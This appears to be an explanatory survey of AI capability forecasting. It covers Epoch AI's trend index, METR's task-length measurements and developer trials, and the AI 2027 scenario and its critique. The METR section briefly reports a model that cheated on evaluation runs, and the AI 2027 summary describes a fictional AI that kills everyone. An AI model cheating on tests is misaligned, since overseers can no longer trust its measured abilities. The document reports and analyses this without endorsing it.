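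The panel's question is technically still open, because AI has matched superforecasters but not beaten them. If AI pulls ahead soon, even the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 will have been too late. Simple extrapolation came close to the date of parity. The institute's own trend line put overall parity at around November 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which extended a similar line in July, put it about six months later.

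None of these tests covers conditional questions, which LEAP increasingly asks and which make up most of its latest waves. One such question is how many people will die of malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS in 2050 if AI progress is slow or rapid. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives median expert forecasts of 1.65 million deaths in the slow case and 500,000 in the rapid one. At most one of these forecasts can ever be compared with a result. By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* rated AI as equal to the best people on ordinary questions, but reported that the institute had found it significantly worse on conditional ones about a year earlier. A new test is under way.

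## Epoch AI's move from timeline models to measured trends

Surveys and panels collect people's judgements about the future, whereas Epoch AI mostly measures past trends and extrapolates them. Early on, though, it also looked for guidance in models that predict when advanced AI will arrive. In a 2023 review, it compared ten forecasts of general or "transformative" AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did). Five forecasts came from explicit models and five from the judgement of a person or group. Staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it.

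### The 2023 review and biological anchors

Among the models, the staff gave half of their total weight to Cotra's biological anchors.

| Model | What it extends into the future | Median date | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power that developers can afford | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | The record of AI research so far, treated as a run of failed trials | After 2100 | 0.28 |
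| Phase transitions | The gaps between past economic revolutions | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards simulating a human brain | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Insights | The rate of major discoveries in AI | After 3000 | 0.03 |

Cotra's model first estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, based on biological comparisons. These include the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, all the computation performed over the course of evolution to produce the brain, and estimates that start from the size of the brain or the genome. The model weights these estimates to get a probability distribution for the requirement. It then projects how much computation a developer could afford each year, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and more efficient algorithms. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that a developer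 can afford the required computation by then. For example, if a developer can afford 10²⁵ operations today and its effective budget grows tenfold every three years, it will reach a requirement of 10³¹ operations in 18 years and one of 10³⁴ in 27.

A critic can dispute any of these inputs and see how the date changes, which is an advantage over a bare guess. But nobody can measure the most important input, the amount of computation required, and estimates of it run from 10²⁴ operations to 10⁵². OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the lowest estimate, and GPT-4 did not transform the economy, which rules out only the very bottom of the range.

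The choice of model mattered as much as the inputs. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.42. Averaging the five models gives about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 with the first person's weights and about 26% with the second's. Using everyone's weights, Epoch AI got a combined median of 2089 from the models and 2045 from the judgement-based forecasts, of which staff trusted Samotsvety's most. Cotra had already moved her own forecast to 2040. The review was a useful guide to the disagreement, but its combined dates depended heavily on how staff weighted and combined the forecasts.

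### Trends in computing power and efficiency

Epoch AI could do more to measure the other half of Cotra's calculation, the resources available to developers. It estimates the training compute of individual models (the total number of operations used to train them) and has added many other data series. By late 2025, it was charting AI companies' revenue, though one chart included Anthropic's own projections as well as past revenue (Epoch AI, 2025). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists newer work on the price of a given level of AI performance, how many people use AI almost daily, and OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

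Such trends are easier to check than a timeline model, but they don't always hold. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include estimates of 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, from 2020, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, from March 2023, which is growth of about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have used about 8 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, a twelfth of that, and the top of its range is a quarter of it. GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, but it probably took less computation.

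xAI, however, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5. That is fairly close to the extended line. The trend therefore broke for OpenAI's main model but roughly held for the largest training run at any company, and a forecaster who had predicted only that "training compute will keep growing" could claim to be right or wrong. Developers had also found other ways to improve models, such as more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

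Efficiency is even harder to extrapolate. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same performance, and their estimates range from about a 3-fold to about a 60-fold reduction. Over two years, those rates compound to about 9-fold and 3,600-fold.

Epoch AI's own data can produce almost the whole range, depending on which models one compares. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B roughly matched GPT-4 on Epoch AI's combined index 15 months later with a seventh of the computation, a gain of about 5-fold a year. DeepSeek-V3 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet just six months later with an eighth of the computation, a gain of about 55-fold a year. Small errors can greatly change the annual rate over so short a period. If Anthropic used half as much computation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Epoch AI estimates, the second figure falls to about 14-fold. Part of the apparent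 gain may also come from tuning models to benchmarks. Qwen2-72B and DeepSeek-V3 both have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of such models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively.

A forecaster who predicts AI abilities from these inputs has to combine a compute trend with a very uncertain efficiency trend, then estimate what abilities the result will produce. Measuring abilities directly and extrapolating the trend avoids both steps.

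### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to measure a trend in AI capabilities, because it doesn't distinguish between models once they all score close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The index used nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

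The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score, as a fraction, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

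| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To get from a score *s* to a capability, we can turn the equation round:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *α*

A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has log-odds of 0.94. Dividing by the benchmark's slope of 0.21 gives 4.5, so the model's capability is about 150, 4.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If another model scores 59% on WeirdML, its log-odds are 0.36, and dividing by that benchmark's slope of 0.08 also gives 4.5. The two models have the same capability, although they share no benchmark results.

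This example assumes that the difficulties and slopes are known. Epoch AI actually estimates them together with the capabilities, from the whole table of scores. It can do this because the tests overlap, meaning that some models took more than one. If models that took both test A and test B did worse on B, B is probably harder, and a model that took only B should get credit for that. A chain of overlaps can connect an old test to a new one even if no model has an informative score on both. To limit noise, Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It leaves release dates and training compute out of the calculation, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

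The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. A model at 160 is therefore half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Adding new results to the ECI can also change old scores. In the data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in the September 2026 edition GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead. Forecasting questions about the ECI therefore need to name an edition, as questions about FrontierMath do.

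### The change of slope in 2024

A single scale covering several years let Epoch AI test whether progress had sped up. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted one straight line to their scores, then two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 break dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration, although the two slopes imply 85%.

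Two lines can always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used two standard statistical criteria that penalise extra flexibility. Both criteria favoured two lines, by factors of about 13 and 6. In 2,000 random resamples of the 17 records, two lines scored better about 90% of the time on the first criterion and 80% on the second. This is good evidence of a speed-up, but much weaker evidence about its size or date. The 90% range for its size is 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast, and the range for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also acknowledges in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break.

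Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test closer to real forecasting. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

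Several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The three measures that showed acceleration also focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by trial and reward. Progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI puts growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The scores in the same update don't fit well with the idea that reasoning caused the whole speed-up. Among non-reasoning models, the record rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. Either progress also sped up among non-reasoning models, or GPT-4 was so far above the trend that any line starting there is too flat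 at first.

### How the starting date changes a forecast

The same scores show how much a one-year forecast depends on the period a forecaster uses. GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 155.1 on 11 December 2025. Each row of the table is based on a straight line from an earlier record-holder through GPT-5.2 Pro, extended by a year.

| Starting model | Growth per year | Forecast for 11 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
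| GPT-4, March 2023 | 10.5 points | 165.6 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 14.8 points | 169.9 |
| o1, December 2024 | 12.6 points | 167.7 |

The highest and lowest forecasts are about 4 points apart, or nearly four months of progress at the recent rate. Starting from o1 instead of o1-mini, which came out only three months earlier, lowers the forecast by 2 points. A very short period gives absurd results. For example, a line starting from Gemini 3 Pro, which set its record 23 days before GPT-5.2 Pro, rises by 32 points a year and reaches 187.

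All three forecasts in the table were too low with a month still to go. By 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

Epoch AI's own line provides a fairer test, because it used more data and came with a stated range. Epoch AI used scores available on 1 September 2026 to extend its trend to January 2027. The forecast for 12 November was 168.0, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above the line, about five months of progress, and was barely inside the interval. One result can't show whether the intervals are well calibrated, and part of the difference could come from refitting the index. But this was a large error for a ten-week forecast from a trend that had looked so steady.

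The error also changed direction quickly. On 1 September the record had not changed since June and was nearly 3 points below the trend line. Someone who checked that day could have concluded that progress was slowing, and ten weeks later that it was speeding up.

Readers who distrust Epoch AI's trend line can download the data, leave out a model or change the starting date, and get a new forecast within minutes, which they can't do with a panelist's intuition. But Epoch AI still had to use its own judgement to choose which benchmarks to include, which models to call reasoning models and where to start the line.

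Past data also can't show whether the trend will last. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, a straight line through past scores will keep giving forecasts that are too low. But the estimate is too uncertain to give much guidance on how much steeper the line should be.

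### What an index score means outside the index

The ECI cannot fully replace biological anchors. Cotra's model could produce a date for transformative AI because it included an estimate, however speculative, of what transformative AI would require. Nobody knows what ECI score would be enough for transformative AI, so even a perfect forecast of the index would not answer the question Epoch AI asked in its 2023 review.

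Converting the scores into METR's time horizon gives them a more practical meaning. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is much messier than a benchmark task. The ECI forecast could still be accurate if he is right, because the error could lie entirely in inferring useful work from test scores.

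## METR's task-length trend as a forecasting tool

METR's time horizon expresses AI ability in hours of human work, which is easier to grasp than an index score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, but Witkin thinks it is almost no guide to such systems. When METR first published the trend in March 2025, the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Eleven months later, the best model was nearly two doublings ahead of that pace.

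### From timed humans to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A typical one-hour task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a program to do it. METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

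METR then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and scored each run as a pass or a fail. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. If a task takes a person a time *t*, the model's predicted chance of success is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *h* and *β* are the numbers that best fit that model's results. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, determines how steeply success falls. If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1, its predicted success rate is 80% on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. In general,

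80% time horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

A smaller *β* makes the curve shallower and moves the two horizons further apart. For the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) equates a fourfold gap with two doublings, or about 14 months of progress at the original rate.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which on this scale means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, and found nearly the same rate for the 80% horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential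 growth.

A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. It doesn't mean that a model can work alone for that long, since models usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

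METR's task lengths also reflect the time a newcomer to the project would need. On fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. A forecaster who reads "eight hours" as a day's work by an experienced employee could therefore be wrong by a large factor even if the trend holds.

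### Two revisions in early 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and more than twice as many tasks that take people at least eight hours as the previous version. The trend changed when METR re-estimated 14 existing models with the new version.

| Model | 50% horizon on the original tasks | 50% horizon on the new set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
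| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

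On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had penalised steep curves, so all the fitted curves were slightly too shallow. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The 89-day doubling time METR had calculated in January was therefore probably a little too short.

### Testing the trend on later models

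Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is

forecast = 60 minutes × 2^(346 / *D*)

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Leading models from 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 models only | 5.4 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, as METR measured them in January 2026 | 15 hours |
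| 70 days | Scores on SWE-bench Verified | 31 hours |

METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times the forecast from the paper's main trend, which would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027. Even the fastest rate in the paper's uncertainty interval, a doubling every 166 days, gives only 4.2 hours. The 60-minute and 12-hour measurements are not strictly comparable, because only the second includes the March correction. But a 20% change in either would still leave the forecast far too low.

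A similar miss was already visible in January, when METR (2026) published a note by one of the paper's main authors. He estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, whereas a 207-day doubling time implies about 2.5-fold growth. He also warned that many readers overstated how precise the measurements were.

METR calculated the 89-day rate from data that included Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so most of the year that it seems to predict much better had already happened. A fairer test starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and covers only the 73 days to Opus 4.6. The 89-day rate then gives 9.4 hours and the long-run rate of 196 days gives 6.9 hours, both too low.

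Kwa and colleagues had noticed signs of faster growth. OpenAI's o3, which they added in a revised version of the paper, was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain. But only seven leading models had come out in 2024 and early 2025, so they had little confidence in a trend based on that period alone. Their central forecast was that models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, in mid-2029, but they said the faster trend could bring that forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

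From Opus 4.6's 12 hours, task length would reach 167 hours in April 2028 at the slow rate and in January 2027 at the 89-day rate. Both dates are before the paper's 80% interval, which starts in mid-2028. The paper correctly predicted exponential growth, and its error came from the years used to estimate the rate.

Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that the long-run trend implied a horizon somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which accounted for more than half of the doublings she had expected in the whole year.

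### Running out of hard tasks

The 12-hour figure has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

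METR's March analysis shows how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on reasonable choices.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors in length | 5.3 hours |

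Counterintuitively, giving the model extra credit on easy tasks lowers its 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model occasionally fails one, the whole fitted curve has to become shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Adjusting for errors in task length matters because, when length estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated.

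The 2025 forecast is still too low under these alternatives. The lowest figure, 5.3 hours, is well above 3.2, and the same adjustments make little difference to models as old as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a 143-day doubling time predicts almost exactly 5.3 hours. The test therefore rules out the slow trend with some confidence but is consistent with a wide range of faster ones.

Critics had complained before Opus 4.6 that there were too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that progress in 2025 was at horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 of the original tasks. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars.

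*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although the later model was obviously better. This objection is weaker than it looks because all of the models attempt much the same tasks. If the one-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, they raise every model's estimate together, which distorts the comparison between models less than the individual estimates. For that reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. The argument works less well over long periods, because GPT-4's estimate depends mostly on tasks that take minutes and Opus 4.6's on tasks that take hours, so an error in the long tasks can change the slope.

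Nguyen and Fithian found a different irregularity when they reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI increases with its length, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of length. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily at other lengths. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

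GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, so leading models crossed most of this easy stretch between those releases. The later climb from one hour to 12 was about twice as fast, even though it wasn't easy in the same way. If the measurements are roughly right, AI ability accelerated more than METR's chart suggests.

The problem at the top of the scale got worse with newer models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. At the 89-day doubling rate, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals more than 13 months of progress. Adding tasks can't fix this alone, because the estimate depends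 on what should count as success.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend and follows METR's fitting rule by omitting every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This keeps very noisy measurements from distorting the trend line, but it also removes the strongest models first, so the line could be slow to reflect a real acceleration.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

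METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence about AI's ability to speed up AI research. The update includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

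Astra provides a longer test of the rate METR published in January. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, 283 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the fast trend (doubling every 89 days) gives 48 hours, and the long-run trend (doubling every 196 days) gives 14.5 hours. If Astra's reported "about a working week" means 40 hours, the fast trend was about 20% too high and the long-run trend was too low by a factor of nearly three. Forty hours is also Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year. The comparison is rough because METR used new tasks and the working-week figure is rounded and second-hand.

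So far there is no sign of the slowdown that some people expected. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year. (Newsroom America and Faisal both write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven, and a reader who takes four as the starting point will miss how badly the first forecast did.)

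The open-ended tasks gave less impressive results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support part of Witkin's criticism that METR's usual tasks, which a program can mark, leave out much of what makes real work hard.

METR's new judgement tasks don't settle whether models' ability on such work is growing more slowly. To draw a second trend line, METR would need to repeat the tasks on several generations of models. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the model worked. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones. Naam, however, argues from company data that progress on real research work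 is already falling behind METR's original trend.

METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains were noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

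This measure can keep rising as models improve, since there is always more speed to gain. But it covers a single task, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Its history is also too short to extrapolate from.

### Timing developers with and without AI

METR's trials with working programmers are a check on benchmark results. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

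Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the latter had a time horizon of about an hour. That horizon is compatible with the finding that AI did not save them time, because it compares AI with a capable newcomer. These developers knew their code thoroughly and could often fix a problem faster than they could explain it to a model and check the result. Someone who had inferred from the horizon that AI would save them time would still have been wrong.

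METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it on 24 February 2026. Developers from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. But METR thought that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, and that its estimates of the time saved were too low.

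The main reason was selection. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Suppose all tasks are equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers held back half of the tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving would be only 17%, and if they held back all of them it would be zero. Such a trial will underestimate the saving more as AI becomes more useful.

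METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It decided to redesign the experiment.

Asking people how much time they save avoids the problem of refusals, but the developers in the first trial had been wrong even about whether AI was helping them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly twelvefold productivity gain to METR in autumn 2026, but the same doubt applies to that figure.

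## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about how AI may advance and what companies and governments may do as it does. A METR trend line covers only AI's progress, measured by the length of task it may complete by a given date. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up its research. Astral Codex Ten's summary at the launch said that agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model and an arms race begins. In one ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s.

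### How a story can serve as a forecast

A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contained 20 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of coming true, the chance of all 20 coming true would be only about 12%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

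Specific claims with dates can also be graded without the whole story coming true. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a four-step method. Forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast reality is moving relative to the story and stretch or compress the rest of the schedule to match. For example, if developments that the story placed 10 months after publication actually took 15, reality is moving at 67% of the predicted pace, and something due after 30 months should take 45.

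The last step assumes that the ratio will stay the same, which is a big assumption for *AI 2027*. The scenario describes fairly ordinary progress in its first two years and a sudden acceleration in its third, as AI takes over AI research. Progress could match the scenario until the end of 2026 and then fail to accelerate. The project's team doubted that anyone would know by then whether the acceleration would begin in 2027.

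The 2027 in the title was closer to the year some of the team thought most likely than to the date they expected. The most likely year can fall well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 55% thinly over later years. The median then falls after 2029, even though 2027 is the most likely single year. According to AXRP, the story's schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, his estimate and his colleagues' were later, as he wrote on X in a post quoted by Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report relaying The Guardian. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the supporting timeline forecast, had expected the first big milestone to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

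If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, that alone won't refute the authors' median forecasts. For the same reason, an author whose median was 2030 would deserve only partial credit if the scenario happened on schedule.

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario dated at least two events too late. It put American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, as one of his co-authors notes in an otherwise glowing review on Astral Codex Ten.

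### The original timeline model and its critic

The project supported the scenario with a computer model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does an AI researcher's programming 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The most thorough criticism came in mid-2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the model's code.

The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's 80% time horizon until it reached a length that the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. They started from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% of their probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve,

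time for *n* doublings = 4.5 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the start of 2029, whatever the starting point. The table compares the two curves for the lengths that two of the forecasters chose and for one a hundred times longer. It leaves out the model's other adjustments.

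| Time horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 working years | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |

The first two forecasters disagreed by a factor of 80 about what a superhuman coder needs, yet on the superexponential curve this changes the date by only eight months. Someone on Reddit started the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still produced many dates in the 2020s. The curve's shape strongly affects the date even if, as the authors could reply, they used it only up to a threshold and its behaviour at infinity doesn't matter. Titotal thought they had given very little reason to choose it.

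Past data couldn't justify the choice of curve either. titotal fitted another three-parameter curve to METR's measurements, and it matched them about as well. For 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months.

The model then added a further acceleration, even to the curve with a constant doubling time, because AI would help with AI research before it fully automated programming. When titotal ran the calculation backwards, it implied a much greater speed-up since 2022 than the 3% to 30% that one of the forecasters believed had occurred.

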